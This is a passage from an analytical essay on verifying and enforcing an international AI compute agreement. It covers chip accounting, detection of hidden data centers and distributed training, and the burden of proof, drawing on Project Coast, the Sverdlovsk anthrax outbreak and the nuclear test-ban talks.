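*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which auditors compare hashes of the model, its instructions, its tools and its data sources with a declared list. This would reveal a change to any listed component, but it would also flag harmless updates. A company that updated its product every week would need constant inspections. The agreement could instead require a new test after a certain amount of further training, when major tools are added, and at fixed intervals.

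### Testing before training is finished

A capability limit's main advantage is that it targets what makes a model dangerous. If a developer learns to build the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below a compute limit, but a good test would still detect what it can do. The developer also gains nothing by moving work from training to fine-tuning or distillation. A large model that does only harmless things can remain legal.

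The main disadvantage of testing is that inspectors cannot test a model before it exists. By the time they find a breach, the developer can copy the model, or someone can steal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, limits training largely for this reason. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control inference as well as training. This is a strong objection to using tests to enforce a ban on building a model, but it is weaker against rules on use and release, because inspectors can still test a model before it is used or released.

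Compute could provide an earlier warning. The European Union's compute threshold already triggers a risk assessment, but no regulator independently checks the figures that companies report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favors such thresholds because a company's own engineers and lawyers can easily tell when one applies. *Beyond the Threshold* would tie the threshold to the most capable publicly known model, so that it could change without new legislation. That could move the threshold in the wrong direction, because it would rise as leading models use more compute, even though better methods let developers reach a given dangerous ability with less.

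A fixed trigger could start a series of tests during training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days, and inspectors test the model at 10²⁴ FLOP and again each time the total doubles. They would test it six times, but the last two tests would be about 46 days apart. If they tested it after every 10 percent increase in the total instead, they would need 38 tests, and the longest gap would be about nine days.

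Even the tighter schedule could miss an important change, because reasoning training can improve a model a lot with little compute, as it probably did for OpenAI's o1. So inspectors would also need to test the model during each new stage of training, however small.

Developers would also have to stop before reaching the limit. If the limit were a score of 60 percent and larger budgets could add 12 points, a developer using an ordinary budget would have to stop at 48. That margin would block some models that would have stayed under the limit, and it might still be too small if the developer later added better tools. The model would also go untested if the developer trained it on chips that inspectors did not know about.

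## Can undeclared chips, sites and money be found?

A state that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would need chips, a building, electricity, money and staff. Other governments would probably notice a secret site with 100,000 chips, but one with 1,000 could pass for an ordinary small data center. Counting chips as they leave the factory is probably the most useful check, though the count would have to be extremely accurate to enforce a strict limit on training. Money is easier to hide. South Africa's government concealed the budget of a banned weapons program for about a decade, even from most of its own auditors.

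### Project Coast and the secret defense account

South Africa ratified the bioweapons treaty in 1975. In 1981 its apartheid government began Project Coast, which developed poisons for assassinations and chemicals for crowd control. The work took place at companies that looked private but belonged to the military. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) describes the two main ones, Delta G Scientific for chemistry and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories for biology. The directors held the shares on paper, but they had to sign undated forms giving up the shares, which an auditor kept in his safe.

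Project Coast's money came from the Special Defence Account. About 49.6 billion rand passed through this account between 1974 and 1995, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses. Project Coast's budget from April 1987 to March 1993 was 270 million rand, about half a percent of that and too small for anyone to have spotted from the account's totals.

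Until 1979 a minister could certify that secret money had gone where it should. Parliament then ordered the Auditor-General to check, but the finance minister could limit what he saw, and for three financial years the most sensitive parts of the account had no outside audit. The TRC found that in 1981 the Auditor-General agreed that a retired general would certify the account for him without revealing what the projects were. From 1986 selected auditors could read the financial files, but at first not the operational ones. They could confirm that someone had authorized a payment without learning what it was for.

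Project Coast's own auditors also depended on paperwork. Wouter Basson, the military doctor who ran the project, would hand an officer an envelope of payment instructions outside an intelligence office. The officer testified that Basson's signature was enough to send millions abroad, but Basson told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that payments needed several approvals. The internal auditor checked signatures and budget totals but saw no invoices, and the external auditor never inspected the laboratories. When the military's Inspector-General asked for an independent audit, Basson advised against it on security grounds and prevailed.

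One general, Witkop Badenhorst, did object. He took over military intelligence in 1989 and made the officers in charge of secret projects justify their spending in detail, but he could not apply the rule to Project Coast because it belonged to the medical service.

### How investigators traced the money

A government office for investigating serious fraud began looking into Project Coast in 1992. By then the two companies' managers had bought them from the state on generous terms, and journalists reported on the sales. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy. Soon afterwards, investigators found four trunks of project documents at an associate's home. The TRC used the documents to question the scientists and managers at public hearings in 1998.

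Gould and Folb say the forensic auditor Hennie Bruwer spent seven years investigating the money, while the Mail & Guardian's *Double testimony of bio-warrior* (2005) says four. The newspaper reports almost 100 front companies. Some were in the Cayman Islands, and many kept changing their names and shareholders. An American court had to order a lawyer who had helped set up some of the companies to release his files.

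Prosecutors alleged that 37 million rand had gone from the military to companies that Basson secretly owned, and then into property, including a cottage near Windsor Castle. Basson replied that he had posed as a rich businessman to get around sanctions, and that the companies disguised purchases for the military. The judge believed him and acquitted him of all charges in 2002. Prosecutors were still challenging the verdict in 2005. Investigators had traced many of the payments, but they could not persuade the judge that the purpose was theft.

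The weapons program came to light largely because people suspected its managers of fraud and drug dealing. More careful managers might have kept it hidden for longer. Investigators also had help from a new government, elected in 1994, and from foreign courts and banks. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could not count on such help.

South Africa declared under the bioweapons treaty that it had run a purely defensive program from 1987 to 1992. Even after public hearings, the government had not corrected that declaration when Rappert and Gould (2014) examined the case in *Biological Weapons Convention*.

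A large AI project would cost far more than Project Coast. If a chip and its share of the data center cost $30,000, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, more than 140 times Project Coast's budget for 1991–92. But about $17 billion, at the exchange rate of the time, passed through the secret Special Defence Account over two decades. A government with a secret account of that size could hide a large AI project in it, so inspectors would do better to start with the chips.

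### Counting chips like nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors regularly work out a plant's material balance, using a physical count for the closing stock:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and inspectors try to detect a gap of that size before anyone could build one. For chips, the balance for a country would be

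chips at the start + chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed − chips counted now = missing chips.

Chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium, which plants often handle as a liquid or powder and can measure only approximately. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. But a missing chip can keep working for years, so the number of missing chips that would matter depends on how long they stay missing.

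Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and 1 percent of them are missing. At 40 percent of their top speed, these 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days,

to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how long it would take with other limits and other missing shares.

| Missing share | Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
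|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1% | 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

The times in the table are for the worst case, in which one developer has all the missing chips and can use them together. In reality, many would be broken, lost or scattered among small owners.

UN inspectors in Iraq accounted for 817 of 819 imported missiles, an excellent result. The same accuracy, applied to 10 million chips, would leave about 24,000 unaccounted for, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. To stop a hidden project from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 8,000 chips.

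*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would ban AI training above 10²⁴ operations. About 80 chips could reach that in a year, and a count of 10 million chips is unlikely to reveal that 80 are missing. Enforcing a limit that low would require inspections and informants as well as a chip count.

The figures for new chips would come from factories and customs offices. Inspectors could visit factories to establish how many chips they make, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Chips could eventually report their own locations. Governments already do some of this for weapons. Under its Blue Lantern program, the US State Department checks buyers of American military equipment before it licenses a sale, before shipment, and after delivery.

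Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds that governments would have to watch for new chip factories, control the equipment and materials that go into them, and be able to confirm that a factory has shut down. It helps that few companies can make the most advanced chips. The leading manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands has managed to build.

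### Chips that the count could miss

The opening stock would be the least certain figure. Manufacturers know who first bought their chips, but owners have since resold or discarded some. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) predicts that governments will locate and start tracking a very large percentage of existing chips as soon as an agreement begins, which would leave few to hide. That seems possible for the big data centers, whose owners are well known. But "a very large percentage" could mean 99 percent, and the remaining 1 percent would be the 100,000 chips in the example.

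Hidden chips would remain dangerous as they aged. If a tenth of 100,000 hidden chips failed in a year while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, the remaining 90,000 could do as much as 270,000 could have done at the start.

Smuggled chips would be particularly hard to get declared, because their owners would have to admit breaking export controls and any government that had encouraged the smuggling would be embarrassed. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. To detect later smuggling, customs officers could look for sudden increases in a region's chip imports that its declared data centers don't explain.

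Chinese production is a bigger problem, because the state that buys the chips can also control the company that reports the sales. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, as far behind, with lower yields and worse performance. It predicts that Chinese chips will remain expensive and behind the frontier in 2027 and 2028, and that China will still rely on some smuggling. That limits how many chips China could make in secret.

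But low yields also make false reporting easier. Say a factory processes 1,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips. It reports that 30 percent of the chips work, when 40 percent do. It would then declare 18,000 working chips but make 24,000, and could hide 6,000 a month. Inspectors could catch this by counting the rejected chips before the factory destroys them, since they would find 36,000 instead of the 42,000 expected from the factory's report.

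Total American compute is about ten times China's, and the gap is growing, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. This is a commentator's rough estimate, and the true ratio depends partly on how many smuggled chips China has. If the two countries owned all 10 million chips in the example, the United States would have about 9.1 million and China 900,000. An error of 1 percent in each country's count could then hide 91,000 American chips but only 9,000 Chinese ones. The hidden American chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, while the hidden Chinese chips would need more than ten months. With equally accurate counts, China would therefore take the larger risk, although American officials tend to worry about Chinese cheating.

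A developer might also need few hidden chips. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out. If a developer could do that part openly under a permitted label, it would only have to hide the chips used for the rest. Inspectors would therefore need to check where the output of declared chips goes, even if they had an accurate count of a country's chips.

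### Electricity, heat and buildings

If an H100 chip with its share of servers and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. A site that size needs substations, heavy cooling equipment and months of construction. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts, as much as many factories and hospitals use.

Wasil and colleagues consider what outsiders could detect without the suspected state's permission. The table lists their suggestions alongside rough judgments of the scale at which each kind of evidence would be useful.

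| Evidence | What it might reveal | Useful scale | What a state could conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Chips that left a factory but are in no declared data center | Thousands of chips | Domestic production and older chips |
| Electricity use | A large load with no known customer | Tens of thousands of chips | A site inside a power plant |
| Satellite and heat images | Cooling units, deliveries of equipment and waste heat | Tens of thousands of chips in one place | An underground site that releases heat into water |
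| Construction and suppliers | Orders for transformers and cooling equipment | Large new sites | The purpose of the building |
| Spending | Payments to chip sellers and builders | Hundreds of millions of dollars | The buyer, behind shell companies or secret accounts |
| Staff movements | Experts who change jobs together or stop publishing | Dozens of well-known researchers | Small teams and lesser-known staff |
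| Spies and whistleblowers | Any of the above, and the project's purpose | Depends on how many people know | The purpose, from most of the staff |

Commercial satellites can show objects less than a meter across, and infrared images could reveal heat from a site that is hard to recognize by sight. Nuclear inspectors already use satellite images to check what states report and to plan visits. The Open Nuclear Network, a research group, used commercial images to show new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

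A satellite image of a large building with cooling units shows only that something inside produces heat. The source could be AI chips, ordinary servers or industrial machinery, and the building's owner could have a cover story ready. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods. Images are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Analysts could search them for unexplained demand, much as economists have compared China's power use with its reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated. But Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. A foreign government might also have to steal the grid data, and a site with its own generators might not appear in it.

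Suppliers would be a good source because they keep their own records, as they did of Iraq's growth media imports. But transformers and cooling systems have other uses, so an order for them would show only that someone was building a large site. A chip order is more specific, though a state with old stocks or its own factories might not need to place one.

### Money, staff and informants

Banks could flag unusually large payments for AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. In one American case, a bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. This should work best against private companies and smugglers who use ordinary banks. It would be much weaker against a state that pays a domestic factory from a secret account. South Africa was exposed to foreign banks mainly because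 it had to buy abroad.

Staff could reveal a project even if they said nothing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue in AI, since leading companies already keep many of their best methods secret. A state could also leave its famous researchers in their existing jobs and staff the project with less well-known people.

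Whistleblowers are more promising because they can explain what a building is for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. In 2018, it awarded $83 million to three informants who had revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch misused customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, along with legal support, job protection and secure ways to report.

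These incentives would help little if a state stopped its employees from reaching anyone outside. Regular in-person interviews could give them a chance to talk, and inconsistent answers might expose a violation even if everyone tried to hide it. Baker and colleagues also mention better lie detectors but warn that states could abuse them.

If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. With 30 people it is 26 percent. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because they share the same fears and loyalties and the same guards watch them. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and lasted 15 years before a director defected. AI could also make whistleblowing less likely, since fewer people need to know about a project that automates more of its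 research.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants and intercept messages without anyone's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence. In April 1994 the American and British ambassadors told South Africa's president that their governments were fully aware of the contents and extent of Project Coast. The South African military wrote in its notes that the two countries had no real information about it. A third government could not have known which account was right. The same problem would arise if one party to an AI agreement accused another on the basis of secret intelligence.

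Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If five methods each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a site, and their failures were unrelated, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeded. But the failures would often be related. An underground site could escape both ordinary and infrared satellites, and a small one would be hard to find by almost any physical method. Informants and supplier records add the most because they don't depend on seeing the site.

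### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could avoid building a large site by training one model on many small groups of chips connected over the internet. MIRI found that its draft treaty had not dealt with this well enough. The draft did forbid it, because the limit of 16 H100s for unregistered clusters also applied to chips working together over a network. But if inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

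The original proposal relied on slow connections to prevent this. It set a limit of 25 gigabits a second, which is slower than the links AI developers normally use but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. MIRI later reviewed the research on distributed training and simulated larger networks than anyone had tried. It concluded that the gap was real and proposed that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

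According to the simulations, the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. A violator would need tens of thousands of sites, all with technicians to install and repair the equipment. MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that so many people would keep quiet. MIRI also relies on the initial search for chips and on challenge inspections, which might find evidence linking one site to the rest of the network.

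This is a good argument against very large networks. Even 100,000 H100s in groups of 16 would occupy 6,250 sites. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attracting attention in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 99.8 percent. But inspectors might dismiss that one site as a small business with a few chips. To find the network, they would have to look into the site's ownership, suppliers and internet traffic, and the violator could disguise the traffic.

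MIRI calls it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret. That is plausible for the model sizes it simulated, but the result depends on extrapolating published experiments to a much larger scale. If developers learn to train well with fewer chips or slower connections, there will be fewer sites and fewer possible informants. MIRI's draft would ban research on such methods, but researchers could relabel their work.

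### Is AI easier to check than biology?

For now, a large AI project is physically much easier to detect than a biological weapons program. Roodeplaat, the biological company in South Africa's Project Coast, cost about 12 million rand a year to run, roughly $4 million at the 1992 exchange rate. Gould and Folb found no evidence that it made or stored large quantities of agent, yet it had enough to cause disease in whole communities. An AI developer could not perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month on Roodeplaat's budget.

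A material balance is also less useful in biology, because a tiny sample of a microbe can grow into a large amount. Chips do not multiply, so a country that wants more must buy them or own one of the most complicated factories in the world. Donald Mahley's argument against inspecting thousands of ordinary biological facilities is therefore much weaker when applied to AI, as long as dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips.

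The main disagreement is whether undeclared chips, sites and money will be found. If AI methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years and 410 in five. Its electricity use would fall from 140 megawatts to about 5, then to 0.6. By then it would be too small to find with the detection methods that Baker and colleagues studied.

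Optimists can reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute. A secret project with 410 chips would match the models of five years earlier, while declared projects had moved far ahead. That lead would reassure governments that mainly fear falling behind a rival. But it would not help if a model of a certain ability were dangerous no matter who built it or how far ahead others were. The argument also assumes that declared projects keep advancing. During a long pause, a secret project that kept improving its methods could catch up and then overtake them.

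A finished model is also harder to account for than the chips that trained it. When Project Coast closed, officials ordered its technical records copied to optical disks and the originals destroyed. The military locked 13 disks in a safe inside another safe, and opening the safes required the president, the surgeon-general and a colonel. Yet many of the original documents turned up in the trunks in 1997, and some scientists had kept their own reports. Gould and Folb also found no record of what happened to the laboratory's microbe collection. Similarly, inspectors could find every chip in a secret data center and still not know whether someone had already copied the model.

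## What happens when a cover story cannot be disproved?

Inspectors can have good reason to suspect a breach and still be unable to prove it. The best-known case began in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence agencies suspected within a year that the anthrax came from a military laboratory, but independent scientists did not confirm this until 1994. Governments that limit AI could not wait 15 years for an answer, so they would have to decide in advance how much doubt to accept and how to act on a suspicion.

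### The meat story

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk began falling ill with fever and breathing trouble. Those who died were ill for three days on average. Officials blamed contaminated meat, put up posters about it, and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints on the roads into the city. Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, could tell from the timing and pattern of the cases that the source was airborne. In 2021 he said of the official explanation, "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," according to the NZ Herald. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB officers took away their medical records.

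Compound 19, a military microbiology site, was in the same part of the city. An émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that American analysts then reviewed satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. A State Department spokesman called this "plausible", but senior officials later said they were not satisfied, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*. The United States proposed confidential talks between medical specialists. Soviet officials kept to their story, and the city stayed closed to foreigners.

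Some leading American scientists came to believe the Soviet account. In 1980 the CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime supporter of a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence. Much of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. American intelligence agencies were also responsible for the false charge about fungal toxins. Soviet officials briefed Meselson in Moscow in 1986, and he found their account plausible.

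After his own visit that October, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg went further, judging the Soviet account "very likely to be true" in his memo *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance* (1986). He advised the United States to stop citing the epidemic as evidence but to keep asking what the secret facilities were doing. The second half of that advice was sound, because a weapons program would have violated the treaty whatever had caused the epidemic.

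Intelligence officials had better arguments than the scientists acknowledged. In 1988, three Soviet health officials told American audiences that there had been 96 anthrax cases, 79 of them intestinal. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, pointed out that two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. This pattern fit people inhaling something at work better than families sharing bad meat. The Soviets replied that men got the largest portions and that drinking had damaged their stomachs.

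Einsel also noted that the whole country normally had about 17 intestinal cases a year. But natural inhalation cases were even rarer, at about eight, so the total showed only that something unusual had happened. A Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet attached to the memo weakened the American case by exaggerating. It described an explosion that released as much as 10 kilograms of spores, and it repeated reports of 1,000 or more cases.

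### A map of the victims

Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Meselson's team arrived the next month. The hospital records were gone, so the researchers used a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation. They checked it against gravestones, interviewed survivors and relatives, and obtained notes on 42 autopsies from Russian pathologists, one of whom had secretly preserved evidence.

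In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) listed 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They knew where 66 of these 77 people lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them lived, worked or attended army reserve classes in a narrow zone about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

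Five of the sixty were reservists who lived and worked outside the zone. Their classes inside it had started on Monday 2 April, which helped the researchers date the exposure. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the zone for most of that day. It did not blow that way again before the first people fell ill, and it rarely did for the rest of the month. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

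The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the military site on 2 April. They also found that a single release could account for six weeks of cases, because some people fall ill long after inhaling the spores. American analysts had thought a second cause was necessary and proposed contaminated meat, so they had accepted a small part of the cover story.

The study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted vaccine research. Wampler and Blanton report that American weapons experts "hooted" at the figure. Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Western analysts had also speculated that the bacterium was genetically modified, which took 37 years to disprove, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*.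 That year, 2016, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues published the bacterium's genome in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*.

Investigators could probably have traced the anthrax to its source within weeks, using weather records and a list of the victims' addresses and workplaces. Independent doctors could have made the list in 1980 without entering a military site. The weather records were public, and Meselson's team got them from an archive in Colorado. To show that the work was illegal, though, inspectors would have needed to see Compound 19's equipment and production records and question its staff.

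### Why most alarms are false

Suspicion rarely becomes a finding, partly because honest sites can look suspicious too. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites and one is in breach. Their inspections catch 95 percent of breaches and wrongly flag 2 percent of honest sites. On average they will flag

0.95 guilty sites and 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 honest ones,

so only about 1 flag in 22 is real. A government that treated every flag as proof would almost always accuse an honest site.

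A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. The table assumes that both checks are equally accurate and that inspectors raise an alarm only when both flag a site. In the last row, the second check also flags half of the honest sites that the first flagged.

| Basis for an alarm | Honest sites flagged | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of missing the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
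| One check | 20 | 4.5% | 5% |
| Two independent checks | 0.4 | 69% | 10% |
| Two checks with related mistakes | 10 | 8% | 10% |

Two power meters on the same data center would be closer to the last row, because an unusual but legal job could confuse both. A meter and a supplier's sales records would be closer to the middle row. The Sverdlovsk study was persuasive because its evidence came from sources unlikely to share an error. A widow who misremembered where her husband worked could not have affected the airport's weather records or the deaths of sheep 50 kilometers away.

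Governments could also disagree in good faith about the same flag. If 100 of the 1,000 sites were in breach, a single flag would be correct 84 percent of the time. A government that already believed its rival cheated often would therefore treat one flag as strong evidence, while a more trusting government would want a second check.

### Three inspections or seven?

Negotiators faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, experts from eight countries estimated in 1958 that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look just like five-kiloton underground explosions. Each earthquake could lead to a demand for an inspection.

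In early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept three. Seven was already a concession, since Western governments had first asked for about 20. In January a Soviet negotiator complained that the Americans still tied the number to unidentified seismic events, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. In a later message to Khrushchev, the West acknowledged that the two sides were reasoning differently but said the gap "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). In April the West reportedly offered 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

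Seismologists could not settle this. Suppose the Soviet Union had 50 ambiguous events a year and five were tests. Inspecting three events at random would give a 28 percent chance of including at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 55 percent chance. With three inspections a year, the chance of catching at least one test over three years would be 62 percent. How much risk a government ought to accept is still a political choice, which these figures cannot determine. Daley warns that domestic opponents of an AI agreement could use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

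Failing to agree also had a downside. The United States had held out for better odds of catching a few secret underground tests. The 1963 treaty then left out underground tests altogether, so both sides could conduct as many as they liked, and the National Security Archive notes that these tests became routine.

### Who has to prove what, and how fast?

If the accuser must prove a violation, a government that controls the evidence can wait out the accusation, as the Soviet Union did. Requiring the accused to prove its innocence instead may lead others to mistake missing records for evidence of guilt, as they did with Iraq in 2003.

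An AI agreement could divide the burden of proof. The accuser would have to identify a specific discrepancy, such as 5,000 chips missing from an inventory. The host would then have a fixed time to explain it, using records it had already promised to keep. Failing to produce those records would itself be a breach, so nobody would have to prove how the chips had been used. The promise matters because a refusal suggests guilt only if an innocent host would have cooperated. Sverdlovsk was already closed to foreigners before the outbreak, so keeping them out afterwards was little evidence of a violation.

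The parties would also need to agree on how large a breach must be to matter. Daley's model agreement would define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. At Sverdlovsk, the two sides never agreed on the amount involved. Roughly speaking, a gram could have come from vaccine research, while 10 kilograms would have been an obvious violation.

The more AI chips are hidden, the sooner they can finish a forbidden run. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, it would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP before anyone stopped it.

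| Time to detect and stop the breach | Hidden chips needed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 |
| 100 days | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 7,900 |
| 13 years, the delay between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Yeltsin's admission | 610 |

Inspectors who can stop a breach within 100 days could therefore overlook a site with 10,000 chips for a while, but inspectors who need a year could not. The time needed to stop a breach includes any time the parties spend arguing. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes the hacking abilities of AI models as doubling every four months. At that rate, they would increase eightfold during a one-year dispute.

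Countries can gain time by acting before anyone has proved a violation. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in AI research done by AI or an unusual increase in compute. Developers would slow or pause specified work when those signs appeared. This would avoid arguments about intent, but the warning signs would produce false alarms.

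A short pause does so little harm that many false alarms are tolerable. In the example with 1,000 sites, pausing 20 honest ones for a week after an annual inspection would reduce the total working time of all the sites by about 0.04 percent, and a developer could resume training from a saved copy. Sanctions or withdrawal would do far more damage if the alarm were false, so they should require much stronger evidence.

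### From protest to withdrawal

The table applies this principle to the main ways a government could respond.

| Response | Evidence needed | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | A credible suspicion | The other side can stop without public embarrassment | It can also deny everything and delay |
| Suspending benefits | A discrepancy the host has not explained | Easy to reverse after a false alarm | The agreement must provide benefits worth losing |
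| Restricting chip sales | Several independent kinds of evidence | Slows a violator that needs imported chips | Does little to a state with its own factories or large stocks |
| Leaving the agreement | Near certainty of a serious breach | The honest side can try to catch up | Inspections end and the race resumes |

Protests alone achieved little over Sverdlovsk. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven, and CISSM quotes one Soviet reply as "You are harming the BWC". Around 1982, State Department lawyers studied how to bring a formal charge, but the United States never filed a complaint, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed one in the Security Council anyway. The private protest of 1990 was more effective because a defector had supplied the details.

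A country that suspected cheating could suspend some of the agreement's benefits, a stronger response than a letter of complaint but less drastic than ending the agreement. For example, if the two countries shared safety research under the agreement, one could withhold its contributions until the other explained the missing chips. This would work only if the accused country would rather explain than lose the research, and the research might not be valuable enough.

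Restricting trade is a stronger threat. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get limits that bind both countries. Their proposal is about reaching an agreement, but a similar threat to restrict trade in chips could help enforce one.

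That would work only if China could still buy chips it valued while it complied. If Washington had already cut off everything it could, it would have nothing left to threaten to withhold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and compute. China would also need a comparable way to respond to American cheating, or it would have little reason to consider the enforcement fair.

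### Does an imperfect agreement reward cheats?

Wagman argues that perfect verification is impossible and that governments should instead make cheating detectable and costly enough for compliance to be the rational choice. Suppose a government would gain 10 points by cheating successfully and lose 30 if its rivals caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds

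10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25 percent,

so even fairly weak inspections could deter it. If the only penalty were an angry letter that cost it 2 points, the chance would have to exceed 83 percent. And "caught" has to mean that others are convinced enough to impose the penalty. American analysts identified the source of the Sverdlovsk anthrax within a year, yet the Soviet Union paid little for it.

Critics can point to the bioweapons treaty itself. CISSM concludes that, without verification, a state can cheat on a strategic treaty for 18 years. Throughout that time, the treaty lent respectability to Soviet diplomats' denials of the program. CFR's article describes China as having little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. On this view, an honest country would slow down while its rival continued in secret, and a signed agreement would make the honest country's voters and officials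 less watchful.

The strength of that objection depends on what the cheat could gain before the others responded. The United States saw little military value in biological weapons, so it could tolerate Soviet cheating for years without falling behind in anything it cared about. A few undetected underground tests would probably not have overturned the nuclear balance either. An AI agreement with imperfect inspections could likewise be worthwhile if the largest project that might escape notice would still leave the cheat behind or only slightly ahead. But if one secret training run could produce a lead nobody could close, the 10 points in the example would be far too low, and no penalty imposed afterwards would be enough.
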